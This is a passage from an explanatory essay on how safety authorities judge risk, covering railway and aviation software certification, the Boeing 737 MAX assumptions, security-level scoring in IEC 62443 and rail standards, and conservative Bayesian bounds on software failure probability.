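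The latest amendment to the regulation listed in ERA's glossary entry *Code of practice* is still the one from 2015, but revision has begun. On 24 June 2026 a committee of EU member states backed a mandate for the agency to review the railway safety methods, according to the Swedish transport authority Transportstyrelsen's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026). The review is to distinguish more clearly between significant and other changes and to examine the assessors' role. Michiels and Spanhoff had proposed leaving the risk assessment process itself unchanged. They also wanted to explore bringing cybersecurity into the regulation, which EIM opposed in its *Sector letter to DG MOVE on ERA CSM Review Vision Document* (2025).

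### Failures with a rate and failures without one

To get approval, an applicant must meet the design target and also control systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or process. For these failures, the regulation requires safety and quality processes from recognised standards, at a strictness that matches the target, but sets no separate number.

IEC 61508, the international standard on which many industries base their own, divides the problem in the same way. Random failures come from hardware that degrades, and engineers calculate how often they happen. Suppose two identical computers check every signal command, and the signal turns green only if they agree. Each has a dangerous hardware failure once in 100,000 hours, and a self-test finds the failure within an hour. Between them, the computers fail twice in 100,000 hours, and each time the chance that the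 other fails within the next hour is 1 in 100,000. Both are therefore faulty at the same time about once in five billion hours, which meets the strictest European target.

This calculation leaves out mistakes in the program that both computers run. Such a mistake would make both give the same wrong answer whenever the situation that triggers it arose. To guard against these systematic failures, the standard prescribes methods of design, review and testing that become stricter from integrity level 1 to level 4. For a function that works continuously, level 4 corresponds to between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours, and each lower level allows ten times as many as the level above it. The applicant calculates that random failures stay within the limit and, for systematic failures, shows that it used the prescribed methods.

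The railway standard *EN 50126-2:2017* likewise provides methods for specifying and demonstrating safety but sets no targets for particular applications. It allows integrity levels only for electronic functions.

*Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) explains, for hardware, why systematic failures get this treatment. A laboratory failure rate holds only under similar conditions, and a mistake can invalidate it in two ways. If a designer makes a part too weak for its load, the part still fails at random times, but more often than the handbook predicts. If the high voltage that powers the trains reaches electronics that can't withstand it, they fail at once, and the laboratory rate doesn't apply. Schäbe writes that nobody has described systematic failures with a probability model, "since no one knows how to do this".

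Groups of experts compiled lists of measures against systematic failures from their own experience, sometimes borrowing from other industries' standards. They wanted to make these failures rare enough to ignore compared with random ones. Schäbe finds no proof that the measures achieve this, or that the stricter lists for higher integrity levels are strict enough. It seems impossible to him to calculate how much systematic failures change the computed probability.

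The lists also differ in ways that are hard to explain by any calculation. Burn-in means running new components for a time so that weak ones fail before installation. IEC 61508 requires it at levels 3 and 4, and the car industry's ISO 26262 requires it at its two highest grades. The main railway standards and the avionics hardware standard don't mention it. Schäbe still recommends following the standards, searching thoroughly for hazards, and considering whether the failure data fit the intended use.

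Systematic failures do have a probability, and Schäbe's remark about probability models would be too strong if it meant they had none. He notes himself that the outside event that triggers a design error comes at a random time. Rushby makes the same argument about software. A bug causes a failure whenever the same circumstances recur, but those circumstances arise by chance, so it is reasonable to speak of a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini's data on a command and control system show that testers can estimate this rate if the software fails often enough. But engineers have no accepted way to work it out from the development methods alone. An assessor could use a degree of belief instead, but with an integrity level she doesn't have to state one.

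### Aviation's severity classes and Rushby's puzzle

Aircraft designers look up how rare each failure condition has to be, given its effect. They then develop the software to one of five levels in DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard. Each level has a list of objectives, such as documenting the requirements, tracing each requirement to the code and checking how much of the code the tests cover. Rushby gives the following figures for the four levels at which a failure would affect safety.

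| Severity of the failure condition | Target rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Severe major | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

Each step up the table makes the target a hundred times stricter, but the step from level D to level C adds 36 objectives and the step from B to A adds only two. Higher levels also require people other than the developers to check more of the work, so the levels differ by more than the number of objectives shows. Even so, there is no sign in these numbers that anyone derived the objectives from the rates.

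Rushby calls it a conundrum that meeting 71 of DO-178C's objectives instead of 69 is supposed to bring the failure rate down from one in ten million hours to one in a billion. Nearly all the objectives are about correctness, meaning that each stage of the software matches the one before it, from the requirements down to the code. A program is either correct or not, and further checking doesn't make it more correct. The required tests don't measure the failure rate, because they exercise individual pieces of code instead of sampling realistic flights. In Rushby's view, extra checking raises our confidence that the software has no dangerous fault, and this confidence is a subjective probability.

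Software that meets its requirements can also fail if the requirements are wrong. Rushby considers this the main source of failures in aircraft software. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because certain fuel tanks were nearly empty, and the crew diverted to Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that reported better health was supposed to send the commands. Both had faults, and the one that reported better health couldn't send anything. The backups stayed off because the two main computers had not both reported failure. Checking the code against these requirements would not have revealed the problem.

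### Assumed pilots on the Boeing 737 MAX

The severity class that determines the software level depends on what the crew will do after a failure. The failure is major at worst if the pilots can easily correct the aircraft's behaviour, but it may be catastrophic if they can't.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a wrong reading from a single sensor led an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the approval in a 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, and assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it at once with the ordinary controls.

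Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, but it activated MCAS without simulating the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the bad reading also set off a stall warning and other alerts, so the crews had more to deal with than the test pilots. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

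According to the table, a catastrophic rating would have made the target rate 10,000 times stricter. It would also have ruled out relying on one sensor, because American rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. That principle is older than the numerical targets. ERA's *Report on safety critical components* (2017) describes a traditional approach in civil aviation that used no rate and treated a component as safety-critical if a single failure could lead to a catastrophic accident.

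The assumption that pilots would respond in time had to hold almost without exception. Suppose a function misbehaves once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major failure, and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew fails to respond in time. To keep such crashes to one in a billion hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 may fail. If one crew in 20 fails, the aircraft crashes once in two million hours, 500 times the allowed rate. An engineer who classified the failure as "major" therefore implied that roughly 9,999 crews in 10,000 would respond in time. If she had been required to write that down, she would have expected the authority to ask for evidence.

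MCAS did what its designers had specified, so meeting more of DO-178C's objectives would probably not have prevented the accidents. The mistake was an earlier judgement about how crews would react. The railway applicant who counts on a guard to notice open doors makes the same kind of judgement, and so does an assessor who accepts that two level crossings are alike.

### Consistent decisions and unrecorded doubt

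These rules still have a large advantage over stated beliefs. Two assessors may disagree by a factor of 100 about a program's failure rate but agree that the applicant has met all 71 objectives. If one of them says an objective has not been met, the applicant can produce the document or do the work. Applicants also know in advance what they will have to show. On European railways, a second assessor may not reopen an accepted assessment of the same system if the conditions of use are the same and the criteria are equivalent. It would be hard to impose this restriction if approval rested on the first assessor's personal confidence.

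The safety record also supports the rules. Some years before the 737 MAX accidents, Rushby observed that software certification seemed to work for passenger aircraft, trains and nuclear power, with no major disaster caused by software. But this record doesn't show which of the objectives matter, because airliners also go through extensive flight testing, and companies that can meet 71 objectives may simply employ careful engineers.

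The disadvantage is that the approval doesn't record how sure anyone was. Suppose two flight-control programs meet every objective for level A. An assessor is 99 per cent sure that one has no dangerous fault, but only 80 per cent sure of the other, because its requirements changed several times late in the project. Her doubt about the second program is 20 times as large, yet both receive the same approval, so airlines have no reason to introduce the second one more slowly or watch it more closely.

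An assessor with doubts can question whether a code of practice fits the hazard, or challenge an assumption in the safety case. She can also rate the system one integrity level lower than the evidence suggests, the habit that Bloomfield and colleagues found reasonable. This lets her doubts affect the decision without a stated probability, but it makes the outcome depend on the individual assessor again, which the rules were supposed to prevent.

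Companies can also follow rules instead of thinking about the risk. Michiels and Spanhoff describe railway companies that apply safety rules without fully understanding their purpose, or use them against risks the rules weren't meant for. Their observation is about how companies monitor their own safety, and some in the industry blame unclear legal texts rather than poor understanding by the companies.

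Replacing stated doubt with checkable rules is most attractive when a new system closely resembles those the rule-makers knew. An earthing standard draws on decades of faults on electrified lines, so an assessor loses little by relying on it without a number for the remaining risk. Boeing also drew on real experience when it expected crews to treat an MCAS fault like a runaway trim motor, an emergency for which airlines had long trained their pilots, but the two failures looked different from the cockpit.

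## Why is deliberate attack the hardest case?

Codes of practice and failure records cover faults that engineers have met before. An attacker looks for a fault they have missed and chooses when to exploit it. Signalling now relies partly on commercial computers and networks, so a safety authority has to consider attacks as well as worn relays. Braband cites a report that an attack on a rail company's computers disrupted railway signals for two days in December 2011, though the details remain unclear.

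Railways are also hard to secure. A large operator can't afford to guard its tens of thousands of kilometres of track. Contracts usually require suppliers to support their equipment for more than 25 years, so an assessor who accepts a system today has to consider who might attack it decades from now.

### Why failure statistics don't carry over

Braband's first reason for doubting statistics is that the risk can change as soon as someone discovers a new weakness. Suppose 1,000 identical signal controllers run for ten years without a successful attack. If attacks succeeded at a constant rate, the 95 per cent upper bound on that rate after these 10,000 controller-years would be 3 in 10,000 per controller per year. But if someone then publishes a way into the controllers' software, all 1,000 are immediately open to attack, although nothing in them has changed.

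His second reason is that targeted attacks don't happen at random. Rushby's failure rate for software assumes that a bug's triggers arise by chance. An attacker who knows which inputs make a program fail can send them deliberately, however rarely they come up in normal use.

Beyerer and Geisler (2015), in *A Quantitative Risk Model for a Uniform Description of Safety and Security*, describe safety as a game against nature, whose behaviour engineers can learn from statistics. In security, the opponent studies the defences, picks the weakest point and answers each new measure with another attack. Suppose a system has ten points of entry, nine of which stop 99 per cent of attempts and one of which stops only half. Disturbances spread evenly over all ten would get through about 6 per cent of the time, but an attacker who had found the weakest would get through half the time.

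Braband limits the point about randomness to targeted attacks. Malicious programs that infect any computer with a known weakness are common enough to be counted, and an operator can use the counts to plan repairs. Those counts help little in judging whether someone will try to make two trains collide.

### What happens when someone finds a weakness

Ladkin takes the argument further in *The Notion of Security Risk*. Suppose a program always causes harm when it enters a certain state. As long as nobody knows this, it enters that state only by accident, with some frequency. The same is true if someone knows that a weakness exists but not what triggers it, or knows the trigger but not how to bring it about.

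The chance of harm is far higher once somebody has an exploit, a working method of attack. It then depends on who has the exploit, what they want and whether they can reach the system. If the exploit is already inside the system, it depends only on whether someone is willing and able to activate it. Ladkin asks what probability an engineer should give to an intruder having just quarrelled with a lover and wanting to do damage somewhere.

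He gives the example of a device that cuts off the current in a large building when electricity leaks. Experience suggests that it malfunctions once a year, and the safety analysis relies on this rate. An intruder who gets in through a smart meter could reprogram the device to malfunction, then do it again the day after each repair, raising the rate to once a day.

Ladkin therefore wants a "possibilistic" measure of security risk. It combines the severity of the harm with the barriers that remain, such as the need to find the weakness, devise an exploit or get it into the system. Engineers can check some of these barriers, for example by testing whether the system accepts any outside input. But they can't check that a weakness is unknown to everyone, because a person who has found it may keep quiet, so an engineer who gives a weakness the lowest grade is still relying on a belief about what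 other people know.

### A formula that failed its vote

Many security standards use the safety engineer's method with one term changed. ISO 27005, a general information security standard, uses "likelihood" instead of "probability". According to Braband, the standard lists ease of understanding as an advantage and dependence on a subjective choice of scale as a disadvantage.

IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, defines four security levels by the kind of attacker a system must withstand. Level 1 covers casual or unintended misuse. A level 2 attacker has few resources, general skills and little motivation. A level 3 attacker has moderate resources and motivation and knows this kind of system. A level 4 attacker has the same knowledge but extended resources and high motivation.

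A draft of one part of the series, IEC 62443-3-2, offered a formula for choosing the level in August 2015. The analyst ranks an attack's likelihood from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and its impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), then multiplies the two ranks to get a risk score R. The draft treats a score of 4 as tolerable, so R ÷ 4 is the factor by which the risk has to fall. The required level is:

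level = R ÷ 4 − ¼, rounded down, but never more than 4

| Risk score | Divided by 4 | Minus ¼ | Security level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.75 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.75 | 4 |
| 25 | 6.25 | 6 | 4 |

If the impact is critical, the likelihood rank practically determines the security level. An attack ranked "remote" gives level 1, "unlikely" level 2, "possible" level 3 and "likely" level 4. Two analysts who disagree only about whether an attack is "unlikely" or "possible" will therefore call for defences against different kinds of attacker, and the authority cannot use records of past attacks to determine which analyst is right.

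Braband found no justification for the tolerable score of 4. If the drafters had chosen 5, an attack that scores 20 would need only level 3. He also objected to level 0, which means no security requirements, because designers of safety systems must guard against operator errors and foreseeable misuse anyway.

The draft also fitted badly with the rest of the series. Its formula gave a single level, while the other parts set a separate level for each of seven groups of requirements, such as access control, integrity and confidentiality. In those parts a level describes an attacker, but in the draft it expressed a reduction in risk. Nobody explained why cutting a risk score from 16 to 4 should require exactly the defences that stop an attacker with moderate resources.

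The draft failed its vote, and the committee had to start again. Braband attributes this mainly to the poor fit and to flaws in the theory, but this is his own diagnosis, not a record of the voters' reasons.

### Why ranks can't be multiplied

Ranks only give an order. A major impact (4) is worse than a minor one (2), but not necessarily twice as bad. Braband suggests labelling the ranks with letters and asking what B × C would mean.

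The choice of labels can change which attack scores higher. An unlikely attack (2) with critical impact (5) scores 2 × 5 = 10, and a possible attack (3) with moderate impact (3) scores 3 × 3 = 9. Relabelling ranks 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 5 and 6 on both scales keeps their order and adds no information about either attack, but the first now scores 2 × 6 = 12 and the second 4 × 4 = 16.

Adding the ranks doesn't solve the problem, because the two attacks would score 7 and 6 with the old labels and 8 each with the new ones. A common risk matrix based on ISO 27005 adds ranks that in effect run from 0 to 4. If an analyst multiplied those ranks, every attack in the lowest likelihood class would score 0, however many people it could kill.

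Multiplying the numbers would be correct if they were measured quantities, such as attacks per year and deaths per attack. On some scales, each rank stands for ten times as much as the one below, so the ranks are logarithms and the analyst should add them. On such a scale, a remote attack with critical impact (1 and 5) and a possible attack with moderate impact (3 and 3) have the same expected harm. The draft's formula scores them 5 and 9 and puts them in different security levels.

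A matrix can be useful without the arithmetic. If one attack ranks higher than another on both scales, it is worse whatever labels the scales use. For the remaining cases, a committee can discuss each cell and write its decision there.

### Grading the attacker instead

Under DKE 0831-104, a German railway standard from 2015, the analyst chooses the security level without estimating how likely an attack is. She divides the system into zones, each with uniform security requirements, and the connections between them. For each zone or connection, she first decides whether anyone might attack it maliciously. If not, level 1 is enough. Otherwise she grades the resources and know-how of a realistic attacker and looks up a preliminary level.

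| Attacker's know-how | Low resources | Medium resources | Extended resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| System-specific | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An attacker with extended resources and common know-how leads to level 4, but one with low resources and extended know-how leads only to level 3. The reasoning is that money can buy skills. If several kinds of attacker are realistic, the highest level applies.

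The level then drops by one if any of three railway-specific conditions holds: the attacker needs access to the site, investigators could trace him, or the effect on safety is limited or absent. It drops only once, even if more than one condition holds. For example, an attacker with medium resources and system-specific know-how leads to level 3. If he has to open a trackside cabinet, level 2 is enough, and it stays at 2 if investigators could also identify him. If he could cause a collision from home without leaving a trace, the system needs level 3.

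The general series allows 78,125 combinations of levels across its seven groups of requirements, which Braband reduces to four. He always assigns level 1 to confidentiality and availability, because they have little effect on railway safety, and assigns one shared level to the other five groups. He would also apply all 41 of the level 1 requirements to every safety-related signalling system. Railway safety standards already cover more than half of them, and such systems usually meet another quarter anyway.

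The German method leaves out the estimate of how often attacks will happen. The analyst also doesn't grade the attacker's motivation, because under the standard, location and traceability already cover it. Braband's objection to multiplying ranks does not apply to the method's step of moving to the next rank down, which is legitimate on a scale that only gives an order.

But someone still has to decide which attackers are realistic. An analyst who leaves out foreign intelligence services has in effect judged an attack by them too unlikely to plan for, which could lower the level from 4 to 3. The standard also depends on the judgments that two mitigating factors are worth no more than one, and that having to visit the site hinders a team of experts as much as it hinders a vandal. A vandal with few resources and common know-how leads to level 2, or level 1 if he has to visit the site. Level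 1 is meant for casual or unintended misuse, so it's questionable whether it would stop him.

Under this method, the railway operator and the safety authority decide which attackers the system must withstand. They can make this choice openly for all suppliers, but may have to revise it during the system's long life as specialist skills spread.

Braband acknowledges that critics may find the method too focused on the attacker's capability. As a check, he suggests placing the remaining threats in an agreed risk matrix. If a threat falls in an intolerable cell, the analyst has either chosen the wrong level or found a risk unrelated to safety, such as damage to the company's reputation. The matrix reintroduces likelihood, but only to test a level that the analyst has already chosen without it.

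### Does leaving out probability remove it?

Norwegian specialists have argued about this question since 2014. An older Norwegian standard, NS 5814, defines risk by the likelihood and consequences of an event. A newer one for deliberate acts, NS 5832, intentionally leaves out likelihood and defines risk by the threat to something valuable and how vulnerable that thing is to the threat.

The agency that manages Norway's military buildings used both approaches and asked defence researchers to compare them. Busmundrud, Maal and colleagues interviewed nine people with differing views for *Tilnærminger til risikovurderinger for tilsiktede uønskede handlinger* (2015). One interviewee compared the dispute to a religious war. A supporter of the new standard said that security staff find it hard to judge the probability of being attacked, and that this probability is partly irrelevant. On this view,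 an analyst should assume that an attack happens and ask whether it would succeed.

The researchers went through the new method step by step and found three unstated judgements of likelihood. Analysts consider only the threats they can imagine, and so treat all others as improbable. They then drop scenarios that seem far-fetched. Finally, they may decide that the building isn't vulnerable to one of the remaining scenarios. The researchers concluded that analysts can't avoid judging likelihood and should communicate the uncertainty clearly.

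Their third example is weaker than the other two, because whether a door withstands a crowbar is a question of vulnerability, which the new standard assesses openly and a tester can often answer. The first two apply equally to the German analyst who decides which attackers are realistic.

Busmundrud and colleagues used "likelihood" to mean a degree of belief rather than a statistic, and an analyst may express it in words. They warned that data on past attacks are scarce and may be irrelevant, and that calculating from them can create a false sense of security. Norwegian has one word for both "probability" and "likelihood", and one interviewee thought that having two would have settled much of the argument.

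Likelihood also helps people set priorities. Heyerdahl (2022) points out in *Risk assessment without the risk?* that taking likelihood into account makes an unlikely attack a smaller risk than a likely one. Suppose an attack on a control centre or on any of 500 trackside cabinets could cause the same accident. An operator that treats every attack as certain and every target as equally vulnerable has no reason to protect one target before another. However, one of the Norwegian researchers' interviewees warned that considering likelihood can lead people to neglect rare attacks with severe consequences.

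Heyerdahl found that people expect analysis and a sensible use of resources before an incident, but afterwards look for a failure to protect and for someone to blame. An official who had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 would find that number very hard to defend after the attack happened, even if it had been reasonable.

The Norwegian study relied on documents and interviews. It didn't test which standard leads to better protection, and the researchers noted that such an experiment would be difficult. Doubts about probability have also spread beyond security. Bjørnsen and Røyksund (2025) report that Norway's petroleum authorities have moved from a probability-based idea of risk to a broader one that emphasises uncertainty.

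Beyerer and Geisler calculate the probability of an attack by multiplying three numbers, which express how strongly the analyst believes that the attacker has the motivation, the power and the opportunity. An analyst who chooses 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.01, and a reviewer can challenge each figure. But motivated people look for power and opportunity, so the second and third figures should be estimated for someone who is already motivated. If those are 0.8 and 0.5, the probability is 0.2, which is 20 times as high.

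Beyerer and Geisler admit that these probabilities are hard to estimate. They aim to weigh the risk against the cost of protection so that the owner can invest economically, which the owner can do even if no one else believes the probabilities.

### What the standards require in 2026

The finished part 3-2, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in June 2020, kept likelihood despite the failed vote. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020) requires users to divide a system into zones and connections, assess the risk for each and set a target security level. ISA (2020), the automation society that develops the series, lists steps that include re-evaluating likelihood and impact after considering existing countermeasures, then comparing the remaining risk with the tolerable risk. The text is still current, and Singapore Standards eShop's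 *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) lists a draft national standard that adopts it unchanged.

Railways also have a European specification, CLC/TS 50701, whose risk process draws on IEC 62443. Its developers published it in July 2021 and offered it to the IEC as a basis for an international railway standard, IEC 63452, which Benoliel (2023) expected in July 2025. That standard is late, with the draft open for German comments until 5 August 2026 (DIN, *Railway applications*, 2026) and the European edition due on 15 February 2027.

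In the IEC's draft *Railway applications* (2025), the analyst first compares the initial risk with the tolerable risk. A detailed assessment can then take the same three routes as in the European railway regulation: a code of practice, a reference system or an explicit evaluation. The project also produces a cybersecurity case, which needs approval.

An applicant who follows a suitable code may not have to estimate how likely an attack is, but practitioners still use likelihood. Jorge Aldegunde of the assurance company DNV, who helps to draft the standard, is trying it out on a driverless monorail in the Dominican Republic. In *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde* (Sherwood-Hale, 2026), he described an approach based on likelihood, exposure, attack surface and consequence. He expects an attack to cause far more severe disruption on a driverless line than on one with drivers.

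The draft also affects who has to accept the judgement. Its aim, as IEC states in the scope, is to keep the risk at a level that the railway duty holder (the organisation responsible for the railway) can tolerate. The asset owner approves the risk assessment. According to the British standards body BSI, the draft sets no requirements for the safety case and only gives guidance on how cybersecurity relates to safety. An assessor who asks why a safety case leaves out a certain kind of attacker may be referred to an assessment that the operator approved for itself, and will have to decide whether to rely on it.

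## Can a cautious bound replace a full statement of belief?

An assessor who has read a safety argument usually still has some doubt about it. Most approval rules let her accept the system without recording that doubt. For an ordinary Bayesian calculation, she has to express it as a probability distribution over all possible failure rates. With conservative Bayesian inference, she states only the few beliefs she can justify, and the method computes the worst conclusion consistent with them.

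The idea came partly from the approval of the British reactor Sizewell B in the early 1990s. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence for its computerised protection system supported a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000. The reactor also had a simpler backup hardware system, and a review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the computerised one. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall an informal argument from that time that being reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as true. They worked out when such an argument is valid.

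### The worst belief that fits

An assessor might be 80 per cent sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and say nothing more. We can picture her belief as 100 equal weights on a scale of failure probabilities from 0 to 1. Eighty of them must lie at or below 0.00001 and the other 20 above it, but she hasn't said where. Every arrangement that fits her statement is a possible prior. The chance that the system fails on the next demand is the average position of the weights, so it is highest when each weight is as far up the scale as her statement allows. That puts 80 weights at 0.00001 and 20 at 1, for an average of about 0.2.

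If she has doubt x about a claimed failure probability y, the worst-case failure probability is x + y − xy, which is never smaller than her doubt. To treat 1 in 1,000 as true, she would have to be 99.91 per cent sure of a claim of 1 in 10,000, which is much more than "reasonably confident".

The result is so harsh because it allows for a system that fails every time. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), let the assessor rule this out by naming a failure probability that she is certain the system doesn't exceed. Call this qH (for "high"), the claimed probability qL (for "low"), and her confidence in the claim pL. If the claim is true, the system fails with probability at most qL, and if it is false, with probability at most qH. Weighting the two cases by her confidence gives:

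chance of failure on the next demand ≤ pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

If her confidence is higher than pL, the sum only gets smaller, so the bound still holds. For a new aircraft type, a demand can be one flight.

| Confidence in the claim (pL) | Claimed probability (qL) | Worst probability (qH) | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
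| 99.9% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 99% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

The top row is Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's example. The doubt contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the bound, and the claim contributes about 1 in a billion. The bound is therefore 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the claim is wrong. Cutting the doubt to a tenth cuts the bound to about a tenth, but making the claim a thousand times stronger barely changes it.

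### What accident-free operation adds

Operating experience makes the worst case less bad. Suppose the assessor who has 80 per cent confidence in 1 in 100,000, and no upper limit, sees the system handle 1,000 demands without failing. The doubtful 20 per cent of belief can no longer sit at a failure probability of 1, because a system that always fails would have failed on the first demand. Bishop and colleagues proved in 2011 that the worst prior still has only two points, with 80 per cent of the belief at the claimed value and 20 per cent at a single higher value, z, which the analyst has to find.

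For z = 1 in 1,000, the calculation goes like this. A system as good as claimed survives 1,000 demands with probability 0.99999^1,000 = 0.990, and a system that fails once in 1,000 demands survives with probability 0.999^1,000 = 0.368. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is wrong falls from 20 per cent to

0.2 × 0.368 ÷ (0.8 × 0.990 + 0.2 × 0.368) = 8.5 per cent

The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.915 × 0.00001 + 0.085 × 0.001, or 0.94 in 10,000. Other values of z give a lower chance.

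| Failure probability if the claim is wrong (z) | Chance of surviving 1,000 demands | Remaining doubt about the claim | Failures expected per 10,000 demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.001% | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 8.5% | 0.94 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 19% | 0.27 |

The most dangerous possibility is an accident probability of about 1 in 900 per demand, because a much worse system would have had an accident during the 1,000 demands and a much better one does little harm. Even at 1 in 900, the result is hardly higher than in the middle row. After 1,000 accident-free demands, the assessor can therefore treat 1 in 10,000 as a safe upper limit, which is ten times the probability that the applicant claimed.

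Here too, the remaining doubt affects the bound more than the claimed failure probability does. If the applicant had claimed a failure probability of practically zero, with the same 80 per cent confidence, the worst case would fall only from 0.94 to 0.84 in 10,000. With 90 per cent confidence in the original claim, it would fall to 0.49 in 10,000. More operation lowers the bound slowly, to about 1 in 54,000 after 10,000 demands. It never drops below 1 in 100,000, because the assessor has not said how likely lower values are.

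### The chance that the software has no fault

An expert can get a bound below the claimed value if she thinks the software may contain no dangerous fault. In one of the 2011 paper's examples, an expert is 99 per cent sure that the software fails at most 5 times in 10,000 demands. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the bound is still slightly above 5 in 10,000. If she can put 90 of those 99 percentage points on the software being free of faults, the bound falls to 0.3 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be more comfortable with this kind of belief than with one about a tiny but non-zero failure rate. A simple function, a simple design and a formal proof are reasons to think that the developers got everything right, but they are not obviously reasons to believe in a failure rate of 1 in a million rather than 1 in 100,000.

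*Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes a debate between people who wanted statistics from realistic tests and people who wanted convincing signs that the software was correct. A probability that the software is fault-free lets an assessor use both kinds of evidence. But *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, applies this approach only to software simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that it would never fail in a particular environment.

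Rushby uses it to explain how checking relates to reliability. In aviation, two extra objectives are supposed to make a failure a hundred times rarer, though neither has anything to do with failure rates. On Rushby's account, the extra checking makes it more probable that the software has no dangerous fault, and software without one never fails, however long it flies. If p is the probability that the software is faulty, and f is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, then:

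chance of n flights without failure = (1 − p) + p × (1 − f)^n

The first term doesn't depend on n. If checking to the highest level leaves a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the whole fleet will never have a catastrophic software failure. Rushby thinks this satisfies the American aim that no such failure should happen during the life of all aircraft of one type, but concedes that it doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion per hour.

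Rushby also finds it implausible that checking alone makes a fault less likely than 1 in 10 million, as the good record of airliners might suggest. If it did, only one of 10 million systems checked to the highest level would ever fail critically.

Rushby's argument could reduce the testing needed for a reactor's protection system. Assessors usually give no credit for checking and require enough testing to support a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000. If checking had made a fault only 10 per cent likely, tests supporting 1 in 1,000 would be enough, since 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and testing would take three weeks instead of seven months. But multiplying the two numbers can be too optimistic, because an assessor who suspects careless developers will expect both more faults and worse ones. Suppose she thinks the numbers are equally likely to be 19 per cent and 1.9 in 1,000, or 1 per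 cent and 0.1 in 1,000. The averages are still 10 per cent and 1 in 1,000, but the average of the products is 1.8 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

### Starting with a small fleet

The other 1 per cent matters because faulty software might crash the aircraft on its first flight. Rushby answers that a new aircraft type doesn't start with its whole fleet. Ten aircraft make roughly 10,000 flights in six months. If faulty software fails once in 100,000 flights, it has a 90.5 per cent chance of getting through this period without a failure, so the overall chance of a safe start is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.905, or 99.9 per cent.

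Rushby suggests that f need only be below 1 in 1,000, which ground and flight tests could show. But software that fails once in 1,000 flights has practically no chance of completing 10,000 without a failure, so the overall figure stays at 99.0 per cent. To keep it at 99.9 per cent, the airlines would have to stop after about 105 flights and review what they had seen. Showing by testing alone that f is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failure-free flights, more than any manufacturer can fly before approval. The argument works only if the first step is much smaller than in Rushby's example, or if the assessor believes something about f that the tests haven't shown.

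Once the aircraft are in service, every accident-free period supports a longer one. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, supplied the mathematics. Let P be the probability, before service, that the software is fault-free, and let u be the chance that faulty software would have survived until now. It would survive the same exposure again with probability u², so:

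chance of surviving as long again = (P + (1 − P)u²) ÷ (P + (1 − P)u)

Since nobody knows u, the cautious choice is the value of u that gives the lowest result, which is 2√P ÷ (1 + √P). The same reasoning works for longer periods, although the formula is more complicated.

| Belief before service that the software is fault-free | Survives as long again, at worst | Survives ten times as long, at worst |
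| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

After the A320's software had run for 100 million hours without failure, the flat prior gave a 50 per cent chance that it would run for another 100 million without failure. Someone who believed from the start that the software had a 50 per cent chance of being fault-free can claim that this chance is at least 83 per cent.

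Strigini and Povyakalo warn against completing a partial statement of belief with a prior that only seems cautious. An assessor might be 50 per cent sure that the software has no fault, and assume that if it has one, every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This assumption seems pessimistic, because faulty software would then fail on half of all demands on average. But after 1,000 successes it makes her almost certain that there is no fault, and she would give the next 1,000 demands a 99.95 per cent chance of all succeeding. In the worst case consistent with the same 50 per cent belief, that chance is 83 per cent.

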